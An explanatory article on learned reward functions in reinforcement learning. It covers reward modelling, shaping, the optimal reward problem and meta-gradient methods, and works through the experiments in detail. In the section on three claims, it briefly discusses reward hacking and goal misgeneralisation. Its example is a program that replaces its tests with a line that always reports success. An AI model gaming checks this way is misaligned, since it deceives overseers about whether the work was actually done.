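# Whether future AI systems will learn their own reward functions

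## What it means for a system to learn its reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high score. The rule that assigns the score is the reward function. Programmers usually write this rule by hand and keep it fixed while the program learns. In a video game, the score can be the points on the screen, and in chess it can be one for a win and zero for any other result. Some systems also learn part or all of the rule. Developers may fit it to human judgements, a second learning process may adjust it, or the program may pick its own targets and receive a reward for reaching them.

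Whether advanced AI will work this way matters because designers use the reward function to specify what they want. Once learning shapes that function, its content depends on the data and the course of training, and designers can no longer inspect it as a few lines of code.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and its environment is everything it acts on. At every step, the agent observes the state of the environment (such as the position on a chess board or a frame of a video game), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training gradually changes the policy so that the agent more often chooses actions that lead to more reward.

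The next reward alone is a poor guide, since a move that wins a pawn can lose the game. Agents therefore aim at the return, which adds up the rewards from the present step onwards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the formula:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17, so the agent does slightly better by taking the quicker route. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

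A value function predicts the return. For a given policy, V(s) is the average return the agent would collect if it started in state s and went on following that policy. The reward arrives at each step, but the agent has to estimate values from experience. One common method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The next state is s′, and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent valued a state at 5, then received a reward of 1 and landed in a state it values at 6. With γ at 0.9, the experience implies a value of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. With η at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to 6.4, from 5 to 5.14.

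Some agents also have a world model, which predicts the results of each action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, lists it as an optional element. An agent with a world model can plan by comparing the predicted consequences of several courses of action before it takes any of them. Agents without one can still act well, but Murphy notes that they may need a very large number of interactions with the environment to find a good policy.

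### Why learning values is not learning a reward function

Suppose a taxi driver's reward is the money earned from fares. Waiting at the airport brings in nothing for an hour and then a fare of 60 pounds, while the railway station offers a steady run of short trips at 8 pounds each. After some months, the driver knows which place pays better on a given day and in given weather. These estimates of what each place is worth are a value function. An hour in the airport queue has a reward of zero but may still have a high value. If a new rail link takes away the airport trade, the driver's estimate for the airport falls, but the reward function stays the same. The reward function changes only if the company alters the pay, for instance by paying for good passenger ratings instead of fares, and the driver would then have to learn all the estimates again.

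Many reinforcement-learning systems learn values, so we can't conclude that a system has learned a reward function just because it has learned which situations are good. We also can't conclude this from the learned reward prediction that planning agents often have in their world models. They need this prediction because the environment sends no reward for imagined futures, but its target is still fixed as the reward the environment would have sent.

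In one case a change of reward does amount to a change in the value estimates. Designers who find that rewards come too rarely often add a bonus for progress, a practice called reward shaping. A careless bonus changes what the agent ought to do: in Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Murphy cites a proof from 1999 that this cannot happen if the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

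F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns a number to each state. Along a whole run the terms cancel in pairs. What remains, if Φ is zero at the end of the run, is a constant that depends on the starting state and on nothing the agent does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. When the agent keeps its values in a table, adding the bonus is equivalent to starting V(s) at Φ(s). A system could therefore adjust its own reward and end up with exactly the goal it had before, only sooner. To show that learning has changed the goal, one has to show that the new reward ranks some behaviours differently from the old one.

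### Four meanings of the phrase

Researchers speak of learning a reward function, or a goal, in at least four situations. The most familiar is reward modelling. Developers train a network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge a piece of behaviour, and then use its predictions as the reward. An early version with deep networks appeared in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). The environment in that work supplied no reward; a human overseer looked at pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and indicated which was better. The method treats these choices as noisy evidence about a hidden reward function. If R(A) is the total reward that the network predicts over clip A, then the probability that the person prefers A to B is

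P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

This rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Two clips with equal totals each have a one-half probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that probability to about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the procedure as a cycle: the current policy produces clips, a labeller compares pairs of them, training refits the reward model to the comparisons, and ordinary reinforcement learning improves the policy against the refitted model. The reward therefore changes while the agent is learning from it. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this as a reason to prefer policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise the return and better tolerate a changing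 reward. It also notes that a choice between two clips does not show how strongly the person prefers one of them, and it asks for graded preferences instead.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned the technique into a research programme for building agents that do what their users intend. They split the problem into learning what to achieve, from the user's feedback, and learning how to achieve it, by reinforcement learning. They assumed that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it, which would let people train agents to do things they could not do themselves. They said that success was not guaranteed. Murphy's survey includes reward models fitted to feedback from humans or from another AI among the methods for training language models.

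Other researchers start from a reward they already have, such as a game score, and give the agent an additional one. Papers call the first the extrinsic reward, or task reward, which defines what the designers want, and the second the intrinsic reward. Many intrinsic rewards follow a fixed rule. An exploration bonus, for instance, is larger for actions that the agent has seldom tried. An intrinsic reward counts as learned only if some process changes the rule itself. Typically there are two loops. In the inner loop, the agent learns from its current reward function. A slower outer loop measures how much task reward results and adjusts the function to get more, so the learned reward still depends on a task reward that somebody chose. Murphy describes a simple case in which designers supply a shaping bonus and the outer loop learns a weight for each state and action, turning the bonus up or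 down according to performance on the original task. The underlying theoretical problem is to find the reward function that makes a limited agent do best by its designers' measure, and it is called the optimal reward problem.

An agent may also set its own tasks, or set subgoals within a larger task. Usually, the designers write a reward function that gives the agent 1 if it reaches a goal state g and 0 otherwise, and the agent chooses g, which can be anything from a position in a maze to a sentence such as "shear the sheep". How much freedom this gives the agent depends on how it chooses. If it picks goals that help it earn the task reward, those goals serve an end that the designers set. If it picks goals that are new, or that it can only just achieve, the designers have set a preference for novelty or difficulty and left the rest open.

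The fourth meaning concerns goals that nobody wrote down, and it does not require a learned reward function. A network trained on a fixed, hand-written reward may come to represent and pursue a goal that coincided with high reward in training. When the agent competently pursues that goal in new situations where it no longer matches the intended one, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The clearest example in the essay *Reward Function Design* is that many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. According to the essay, the brain's reward function would score taking the drug as good, but the learned value function scores the plan as bad, and the value function determines the choice. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which in effect edits the reward function to agree with their values. This is an interpretation of human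 behaviour, not a measurement of a machine. However, the mechanism needs only a reward that arrives after an action and a learned estimate that guides the choice beforehand, and many artificial agents have both.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* says that the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". A reply in the discussion beneath *Reward Function Design* instead defines the reward function as whatever function plays a certain role in the learning algorithm, and treats whether the trained agent cares about that function, or is even aware of it, as a separate question. The reply's definition is more useful here because the textbook's wording assumes an answer to that question, which only experiments can settle.

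### Three claims inside one prediction

The prediction that advanced AI will learn its own reward functions combines three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The mildest claim is that developers will use learned reward functions in advanced systems. They already use reward models fitted to human judgements. It is an open question whether they will also use rewards that an outer loop adjusts, or agents that set their own tasks. The relevant evidence is what developers build and whether the extra machinery improves results. Some writers hold the stronger view that advanced AI must learn its utility function, since nobody could write an adequate one by hand.

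A system could learn its reward function without planning toward what that function rewards. An agent trained with policy gradients against a reward model may have no world model and do no planning. The reward shaped its behaviour in training, and the finished agent can act without using it again. Support for the claim that a system plans toward its learned reward could come from a design in which a planner scores imagined outcomes with that reward, or from experiments that find lookahead inside a network that nobody designed to plan. According to *Reward Function Design*, agents that make complex plans generally judge them by the learned value function and not by the reward function, so even an agent that plans very competently could aim at something slightly different from its reward.

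Most of the worry is that the resulting goals will differ from the designers' own. This can happen through goal misgeneralisation or through reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Both problems can also occur with a fixed, hand-written reward function, so a system's goals can go wrong even if it does not learn its reward. Learning may even reduce the difference, since reward modelling is meant to capture wishes that people find hard to write down. Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward function exists whenever good behaviour is possible, because one could reward only the histories in which the agent behaves as intended. At most, this establishes that such a function exists. Whether human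 feedback leads a network to it is an empirical question, which can be tested by putting the trained system in situations unlike its training and comparing what it does with what its designers wanted.

### What would count as a performance gain

Developers have a reason to adopt learned reward functions if these improve performance, so it matters how well experiments show that they do. The basic experiment compares an agent with the learned reward to the same agent without it, on the same task and with the same network and amount of experience. Beating an older program from another laboratory is weak evidence, because the two programs will differ in many other ways. A single pair of runs is also weak evidence. Murphy warns that reinforcement learning results vary so much from run to run that valid conclusions are hard to draw, and passes on a recommendation to report the average of the middle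 half of the scores, with an estimate of its uncertainty.

Both agents also need equal tuning and computing power. This condition is easy to violate because an outer loop that adjusts the reward function is itself a form of tuning. If the loop tries 100 reward functions and trains an agent on each, a fair comparison gives the other agent 100 training runs too, to search for a better learning rate, discount factor or hand-written bonus. Otherwise, the extra tuning may account for the whole gain.

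Systems with learned rewards also tend to have other new features, such as a new kind of memory or a large population of agents that train side by side. Researchers can separate the effects with an ablation, which removes one component at a time and measures how far performance falls. The most informative ablation here keeps the extra reward but freezes it or replaces it with a simple rule written by hand. If performance doesn't fall, the agent benefited from having an extra reward but not from learning it.

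For a forecast about advanced AI, the gain must also persist as systems grow, and small experiments provide their weakest evidence on this point. A learned reward often makes up for some limitation of the agent, and more computing power may remove that limitation. For example, an agent that acts ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.95 looks about two seconds ahead. A learned bonus for moving toward a goal ten seconds away could help it a great deal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent looks about ten seconds ahead and may find the goal without a bonus. Running the comparison with several network sizes and amounts of training experience would show whether the advantage shrinks as systems grow.

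## Reward functions learned for agents that plan by search

A planner that searches only a few steps ahead cannot account for rewards beyond that range. From 2010 onwards, a group based mainly at the University of Michigan studied whether a different reward function could make up for this and similar limitations. Most of the group's experiments with planners keep the planning method fixed and change only the reward function, so the experiments test fairly directly what a learned reward adds to planning.

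### The optimal reward problem

Designers normally give an agent their own measure of success as its reward function. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a paper of 2010, treated the reward function instead as something to choose. They start from an agent A, a range of environments P that it may have to live in, and an outside measure of success F, which scores the agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is

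r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

where h is the history that A produces when it uses the reward function r in a random environment from P. The candidates include the task reward, so the optimal reward function can never do worse than the task reward. Whether it does better depends on the agent, and that takes experiments to find out.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always held food. The agent had to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped, and at every step an open box had a one in ten chance of closing again. Success was the number of meals eaten. This agent learned values by trial and error and did not plan. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions that depended on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. They tried several learning rates and exploration rates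 with each, so the task reward was tuned too.

The effect was clearest when the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave 0.5 or 0.3 for having just eaten, −0.05 for most hungry steps and −0.01 for a hungry step with a box half open. Opening a box therefore improved the agent's reward even when there was no food, and the agent spent the first half of its life practising the route to the boxes. When food appeared, it went back and forth between the boxes, eating from both. With the best reward function that depended only on eating, the agent mostly stayed beside one box, waited for it to close, and ate less over its life.

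In the other experiment, the agent was a planner that controlled a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see a worm only from the worm's own square. The agent built a world model from experience and at every step computed the best policy according to that model. Its reward function had two terms, one for eating and one for taking an action that it had not taken recently in that place.

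| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Task reward | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The planner with the task reward did far worse than random movement. Its world model ignored history, so it predicted worms wherever the agent had found them before, and in most runs the agent got stuck. The best reward function rewarded the agent for continuing to travel through the corridors, while leaving the faulty model unchanged.

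The agent with the boxes was limited by a life too short to learn everything it needed, and the bird by having no memory of where it had just looked. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) generalised the argument in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. An agent without limits that maximises the task reward already does as well as possible, so they conjectured that it would not benefit from a substitute. A limited agent does less well, and a different reward function may lead it to behave better with the same machinery, which makes the reward function another setting of the agent, like its search depth.

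### A corridor with food at the end

To see how this works for limited foresight, imagine a corridor of six squares, numbered 1 to 6, with food worth 10 on square 6. The agent starts on square 1 and can step left or right. A step into the wall leaves it where it is, and the run ends when it reaches the food. Before each step, the agent adds up the rewards along every two-step plan, without discounting, and takes the first step of the best one. It breaks ties in favor of the plan that reaches the food sooner, and otherwise at random.

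With the task reward alone, every plan scores 0 on squares 1, 2 and 3, because the food is at least three steps away. The agent wanders at random and takes 12 steps on average to reach square 4, where the plan "right, right" scores 10. Those two steps bring the average total to 14.

With an added reward of 1 for every step to the right, "right, right" scores 2 on square 1, the two mixed plans score 1 each and "left, left" scores 0. The agent goes right every time and eats after five steps.

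The same bonus causes a planner that looks three steps ahead to fail. On square 5, the agent can eat at once for a score of 11, but "left, right, right" scores 12 because it collects the bonus twice and still ends with the food. So the agent steps back to square 4, where going right is best, then faces the same choice on square 5, and moves between the two squares forever. Subtracting 1 for every move to the left fixes this, because a detour then adds nothing to the score.

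| Search depth | Task reward only | +1 for each move right | +1 for each move right, −1 for each move left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 14 steps on average | 5 steps | 5 steps |
| Three steps | 9 steps on average | Never eats | 5 steps |

### When the added reward changes the goal

The repaired bonus has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is called the potential. In the corridor, γ is 1 and Φ is the number of the square. As described earlier, a bonus of this form cannot change which policies are best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this shaping theorem and showed that the form is also necessary. Apart from rescaling the task reward by a positive factor, any other change can make a bad policy look best in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. The paper traced some well-known failures of hand-written bonuses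 to rewards without this form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

The theorem on potential-based rewards concerns optimal policies, and a planner that looks only two steps ahead does not compute one. Over a plan of H steps, the added terms cancel except at the two ends, so the plan's score is its task reward plus γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). All plans start from s₀, so the added terms can change their ranking only through Φ(s_H). In effect, Φ(s_H) gives the planner an estimate of the reward beyond its horizon. Designers of planning programs have long supplied such estimates directly by scoring the last position the search reaches, a method that goes back to Claude Shannon in 1950. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) proved in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that for every such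 estimate there is a potential-based reward that ranks plans the same way, and vice versa.

They drew a conclusion that weakens the case for learned rewards. If a planner's only fault is its limited depth, scoring the last state of each path it searches by that state's true value corrects the fault completely, and no reward function can do better. A system that learns a potential-based reward in this situation has learned a value function in another form, and its goal is unchanged.

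The agent can gain more than this only if it has some other limitation. Planners for large problems estimate the value of an action from a sample of imagined futures. These estimates are noisy because the sampling is random, and early samples follow poor actions, which lower the averages. Such errors arise throughout the search. An estimate at the last state depends only on where a plan ends, but a general reward function can also depend on how the plan gets there. Sorg and his co-authors reported that, in planners of this kind, learned rewards outperformed even the best estimates at the last state.

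The bird in the corridors needed a route-dependent reward for a different reason. Given its faulty world model, the best policy for the task reward was to stay stuck, so a bonus that preserves the best policy would have kept it stuck. For an agent that learns values, a potential-based bonus changes only the initial value estimates, and Singh and colleagues pointed out that further learning erases this effect. In the boxes experiment, such a bonus would have helped only if its effect had lasted until the food appeared.

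### Learning a planner's reward by gradient ascent

Trying 54,000 reward functions one by one takes a lot of computation, even for a small grid. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues classed the existing results as weak mitigation, meaning that some reward functions help a limited agent. Designers also need a way to find those functions with a practical amount of computation.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, another paper of 2010, introduced a method that improves the reward function while the agent is acting. Their starting point was that a fixed planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so the settings of the reward function are indirectly settings of the policy. The planner scores each action a after an observation o by looking d steps ahead:

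Q_d(o, a) = R(o, a; θ) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) max_b Q_{d−1}(o′, b)

T is the world model's probability of seeing o′ next, the sum runs over all possible next observations, and θ is the set of adjustable weights in the reward function R. At depth 0, the score is R. The agent chooses actions at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with their scores. After each action, the method computes how a small change in each weight would have altered the probability of that action. It keeps a running total of these derivatives, in which older ones count less, and when task reward arrives it moves each weight in the direction that would have made the recent actions more likely. The outer loop, which adjusts the weights, uses only the task reward, while the planner uses the learned one.

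At depth 0 the agent does no planning, and the method reduces to an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm. The "reward function" is then only a list of preferences among actions. Sorg and colleagues also proved that if the reward function has a separate entry for every observation and action, a planner of unlimited depth, with any world model, can produce any policy that the agent without planning can. A flexible enough reward function can therefore store the behaviour itself, so it is hard to conclude from good performance that the system has learned a goal in any richer sense.

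They tested the method on the bird's corridors, with the worm visible this time and the world model learned from experience. They compared each agent that adapted its reward with one that searched to the same depth but kept the task reward. Averaged over 130 runs, the adapting agents did significantly better at every depth below six. With a separate reward entry for every observation and action, all the adapting agents approached the best possible result. With a more compact reward function, based on how recently the agent had visited places, they learned faster at depths three to five but fell short of the best result at depths below three.

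In another test, the agents had a fixed world model that lacked the walls between the corridors. They still reached the best result eventually, but learning took more than ten times as long. Deeper planning slowed learning further, and the agent that did not plan learned fastest. When the bird could not see the worm, planning made agents with the task reward perform worse but helped those that adapted their reward. The last test used a simulated two-link arm that had to swing its tip above a line. The agents had a perfect world model but could not search far enough to find the best action, and a learned reward combined with six-step planning outperformed either one alone.

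### Tree search in Atari games

Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) extended the method to 25 Atari video games in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Their planner, UCT, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many continuations in a copy of the game and averages the rewards that follow each action, favoring actions that look good or that it has seldom tried. In this study, it simulated 100 continuations of up to 100 frames for each decision.

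During the search, the planner added a bonus to the change in the game score. A neural network computed the bonus from the last four screen images. The outer loop trained this network, the only part of the system that learned, on the game score for up to 5,000 games or a million steps. The original gradient estimates were noisy and could make the network's weights diverge, so Guo and colleagues subtracted a running average from the rewards to reduce the noise.

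The learned bonus raised scores significantly in 18 of the 25 games, and by a factor of more than ten in four of them. It produced no significant gain in the other seven, and in four of these the average score fell, by up to 19 per cent. Computing the bonus lengthened each decision from about 200 to 300 milliseconds, so Guo and colleagues also gave the plain planner extra time, either to search twice as deep or to play out twice as many continuations. The bonus still beat the better of these two alternatives in 15 games. The table gives average scores over 20 plays of each game for the four largest gains, one game in which extra search worked better than the bonus, and the game with the largest loss.

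| Game | Task reward | Task reward with extra search | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 33,000 | 826,785 |
| Demon Attack | 5,696 | 72,968 | 121,472 |
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 6,444 | 47,599 |
| Breakout | 48 | 516 | 746 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 99,728 | 60,353 |
| Up'n Down | 127,515 | 144,410 | 103,351 |

This is good evidence that a learned reward can help a planner on tasks that its inventors did not design to show the benefit. Both planners had the same time per decision, but only the one with the learned reward had trained on thousands of games, so some of the gain may come from learning in general rather than from learning a reward. The study lacks a fairer comparison, with a planner that used the same number of games to learn a value function and then scored the last position of each continuation with it. Guo and colleagues also left out games such as Pong, in which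 plain search already achieves the highest possible score, so the share of successes applies only to games with room for improvement.

The learned bonuses looked much like predictions of the future score. In Ms. Pacman, the network penalised continuing towards an enemy before any life was lost. In Q*Bert, it penalised stepping off the edge of the pyramid, even though the character falls for many frames before the game registers the loss. A value function would also signal these losses in advance, so these examples do not show that the system acquired a goal of its own.

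### Whether deeper search removes the gain

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg and colleagues looked for the best reward function at each search depth from 0 to 9 in the bird's corridors, with the worm visible. At depth 0, the agent moved at random whatever its reward. The gain from using the best reward function was largest at middle depths, where it was sometimes equivalent to at least two extra steps of search. From depth 8, where the search always reached the food, there was no gain. The gradient method showed the same pattern, with no benefit from adapting the reward at depth 6, where that version of the planner could search as far as the food. Sorg and colleagues expected that, more generally, a separate reward function would help less as designers became able to build less limited agents.

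The Atari results are less uniform. Doubling the depth of search with the task reward closed about two thirds of the gap to the learned bonus in Breakout, 58 per cent in Demon Attack, and less than 2 per cent in StarGunner. Guo and colleagues did not train a bonus for the deeper search, so their figures do not show how much a stronger planner would still gain from one.

More search also does not overcome some limitations. When the bird could not see the worm, even a planner of unlimited depth ate almost nothing with the task reward, but ate 0.0745 worms per step with the best reward function. In another grid, the agent could not distinguish two squares in a dark room with its sensors, and it kept going in and out, trying to reach the far side. A reward function that discouraged it from entering places where its predictions were poor raised its rate from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, close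 to the 0.0903 of the best agent that went around the room.

More capable systems will still have such limitations. They will search further and have better world models, but people will also give them harder tasks, and no planner can search every consequence of an action in the real world. On difficult tasks they may stay in the middle range where a learned reward helps most. But developers may not use one, because they can often address the limitation itself. An agent that kept track of which corridors it had already checked ate 0.1153 worms per step, about 50% more than the forgetful agent with the best reward function. When the limitation is search depth, developers can have the agent learn a value function instead.

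The planners in this work had few such alternatives. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, noted that the earlier methods learned only the reward and left the planner fixed, then learned rewards for agents that themselves learn. If an agent has a learned policy and value function, a learned reward has to improve on what they already provide. It may also need retraining whenever they improve, since a reward that suits one planner can stop a better one from ever reaching the food, as in the corridor example.

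## Reward functions learned by gradient, and the learning rules that followed

Because the most helpful reward can change as an agent learns, Zheng and colleagues updated the reward function every time they updated the policy. Their algorithm, LIRPG ("learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient"), made it practical to train a reward function alongside a deep-learning agent. Some of the same researchers later used similar mathematics to learn an agent's entire learning rule.

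### Differentiating through a policy update

For each action the agent took, a policy-gradient method moves the policy's parameters, θ, in the direction that makes the action more likely, by an amount proportional to the return that followed. LIRPG adds a second network with its own parameters, η, which assigns an intrinsic reward to each combination of observation and action. One round of training has three steps:

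1. The agent acts with its current policy and records its observations, actions and task rewards.
2. LIRPG updates the policy to increase the sum of task reward and intrinsic reward: θ′ = θ + α ∇θ J_total(θ)
3. LIRPG updates the intrinsic reward function to increase the task reward that the new policy earns: η′ = η + β ∇η J_task(θ′)

Here J is the expected return, α and β are step sizes, and ∇θ and ∇η are derivatives with respect to θ and η. λ is the weight on the intrinsic reward in J_total.

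The derivative in step 3 may look like zero, since η does not appear in the task reward. But η affected the policy update, and the updated policy affects how much task reward the agent earns. The chain rule of calculus connects the two:

∇η J_task(θ′) = ∇θ′ J_task(θ′) × ∇η θ′

The factor ∇θ′ J_task(θ′) is an ordinary policy gradient, which measures how the task return would change if the new policy's parameters moved slightly. The factor ∇η θ′ measures how the update itself would have come out with a slightly different intrinsic reward. The old parameters and the task reward do not depend on η, so they drop out of this factor. For the action aₜ taken in state sₜ, what remains is

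∇η θ′ = αλ [∇η r_int(sₜ, aₜ) + γ ∇η r_int(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² ∇η r_int(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …] ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where r_int is the intrinsic reward and ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes aₜ more likely. Raising the intrinsic reward at some step therefore strengthens all the actions that led up to it. The product of the two factors is the meta-gradient. It raises an intrinsic reward if the actions this would strengthen are ones that bring in more task reward.

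Strictly, step 3 needs fresh experience from the new policy, which would double the amount of play. Zheng and colleagues instead reused the experience from step 1 and corrected for the change in policy with importance sampling, which here means dividing by each action's probability under the old policy.

### One update by hand

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between actions A and B. The task reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The policy has one parameter, θ, and chooses A with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. The intrinsic reward function also has one parameter, η, a bonus for choosing A that starts at 0. Let α, β and λ all be 1, with exact averages in place of samples.

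The agent's expected total reward is σ(θ)(1 + η). The slope of σ at 0 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the policy update gives

θ′ = 0 + 0.25 × (1 + η) = 0.25

The new policy chooses A with probability σ(0.25) = 0.562, which is also its average task reward. The slope of σ at this point is 0.562 × 0.438 = 0.246. Each unit of η would have raised θ′ by 0.25, so the meta-gradient is

0.246 × 0.25 ≈ 0.062

It is positive, and the bonus for A rises from 0 to 0.062. The next policy update pushes towards A about 6 per cent harder, raising the probability of A to 62.5 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent without the bonus.

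In this example, a step size of 1.06 on the second policy update would have had the same effect as the bonus. A learned reward can therefore act as a learned step size. This is one reason to compare it with an agent whose step size is well tuned. With many states, the reward function can do more, such as reward an early action long before the task reward arrives. The meta-gradient in this example also stays positive however large the bonus grows. In practice, Zheng and colleagues kept the intrinsic reward between −1 and 1.

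### Tests on Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues first added LIRPG to A2C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with a value function. They tested it on 15 Atari games in which A2C performed well but still had room to improve. They ran each agent five times per game, for 50 million steps each time. On a scale adjusted for human scores, the agent with the learned reward did better than plain A2C in all 15 games, and by more than 10 per cent in nine. They also gave A2C a small constant reward for every step it survived. The learned reward beat this bonus in every game except Space Invaders and Asterix.

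However, the agent with the learned reward had two settings that plain A2C lacks. One was λ, with six candidate values, and the other, with four, balanced two parts of the reward network's training. Zheng and colleagues searched all 24 combinations and plotted the best results, while plain A2C kept its default settings. If the learned reward had no effect and every combination had as many runs as plain A2C, each of the 25 averages would be equally likely to be the highest. The best of the 24 would then beat plain A2C 24 times out of 25, and would win all 15 games with probability 0.96¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. Winning every game is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward helps. The size of the gains is better evidence, although choosing the best of 24 inflates that too. The reward module also added two networks, much like those of the policy module, so the augmented agent was larger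 and needed more computation.

The experiments with Mujoco, a physics simulator, provide a fairer comparison because Zheng and colleagues did not tune the settings for each task. Five simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, had to learn to move. The underlying algorithm was PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Zheng and colleagues made the tasks harder by delivering the accumulated task reward only every 20 steps. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the learned reward significantly improved performance on four of the five tasks and reduced it on the fifth, which used a four-legged body called Ant.

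They also trained the policies on the learned reward alone, so that the task reward could affect a policy only through the learned reward function. This worked about as well as mixing the two rewards on three of the five tasks, worse for the hopper, and better for a running body called HalfCheetah. A learned reward alone can therefore carry enough information to teach a complicated movement. But the experimenters had delayed the task reward themselves, and the learned reward helped to overcome that delay by arriving at every step. The gain would probably be smaller on tasks with frequent and informative rewards.

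Zheng and colleagues also examined what the reward networks had learned in Atari games by freezing trained agents and letting them play for another 100,000 steps. The intrinsic reward for most actions varied with the situation, so the networks had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. The agents more often chose actions with a higher average intrinsic reward. Neither finding shows whether the intrinsic reward had changed the agents' goal or only helped them reach the original one sooner.

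### One reward function for many lifetimes

LIRPG learns a reward for one agent on one task and optimizes that reward for its effect after only one policy update. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) instead trained a single reward function to help many agents in succession. Each agent starts with a random policy and faces a random task from a family of related tasks. It learns from the intrinsic reward alone over a lifetime of many episodes, after which only the reward function carries over to the next agent.

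The outer loop increases the lifetime return, which is all the task reward that an agent collects from its first random steps to the end of its training. A reward function can therefore earn credit for an episode that goes badly if the agent discovers something useful. To make this possible, the reward function is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from step to step. Its input is the lifetime so far, including the states, actions, task rewards and ends of episodes. The meta-gradient is

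∇η J = E[Gₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ∇η θₜ]

where Gₜ is the task reward from step t to the end of the lifetime. The derivation starts from the fact that the agent's initial parameters are random and do not depend on η. The reward function can therefore influence the action at step t only by having shaped the policy parameters θₜ through all the earlier updates. ∇η θₜ adds up this influence, and the rest of the formula is an ordinary policy gradient for the lifetime return.

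Computing ∇η θₜ exactly would mean differentiating through the whole lifetime, which can include thousands of policy updates. Zheng and colleagues differentiated through only five updates and trained another recurrent network, the lifetime value function, to predict the task reward still to come. Stopping early biases the meta-gradient. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, list this bias as a general drawback of meta-gradients and cite earlier work in which evolution often found better learning algorithms.

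The experiments used four small gridworlds. For each, the outer loop updated the reward function 200,000 times, with 64 lifetimes running in parallel. Zheng and colleagues then used the finished reward function to train new agents.

| Gridworld | What the agent has to find out | Episodes per lifetime | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Which square in four rooms is the invisible goal | 200 | Visiting new squares until the agent found the goal, then going straight back to it |
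| Random ABC | Which of three objects is worth most in this lifetime | 50 | Trying A and C once each, then returning to the better one |
| Key-Box | The same, but the agent needs a key to open the boxes | 5,000 | Fetching the key, then exploring the boxes |
| Non-stationary ABC | Whether A or C is currently good, as they swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 | Taking the better object, but less firmly just before a swap |

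In Empty Rooms, the agent always started in the same place, and the goal did not move within a lifetime. The learned reward worked better than the task reward alone or the task reward with a hand-written bonus for rarely visited squares. Both the learned reward and the bonus encouraged the agent to explore at first, but only the learned reward stopped doing so once the agent had found the goal. The outer loop had trained it on many lifetimes with exactly one goal each, so exploring after finding the goal had never earned more task reward.

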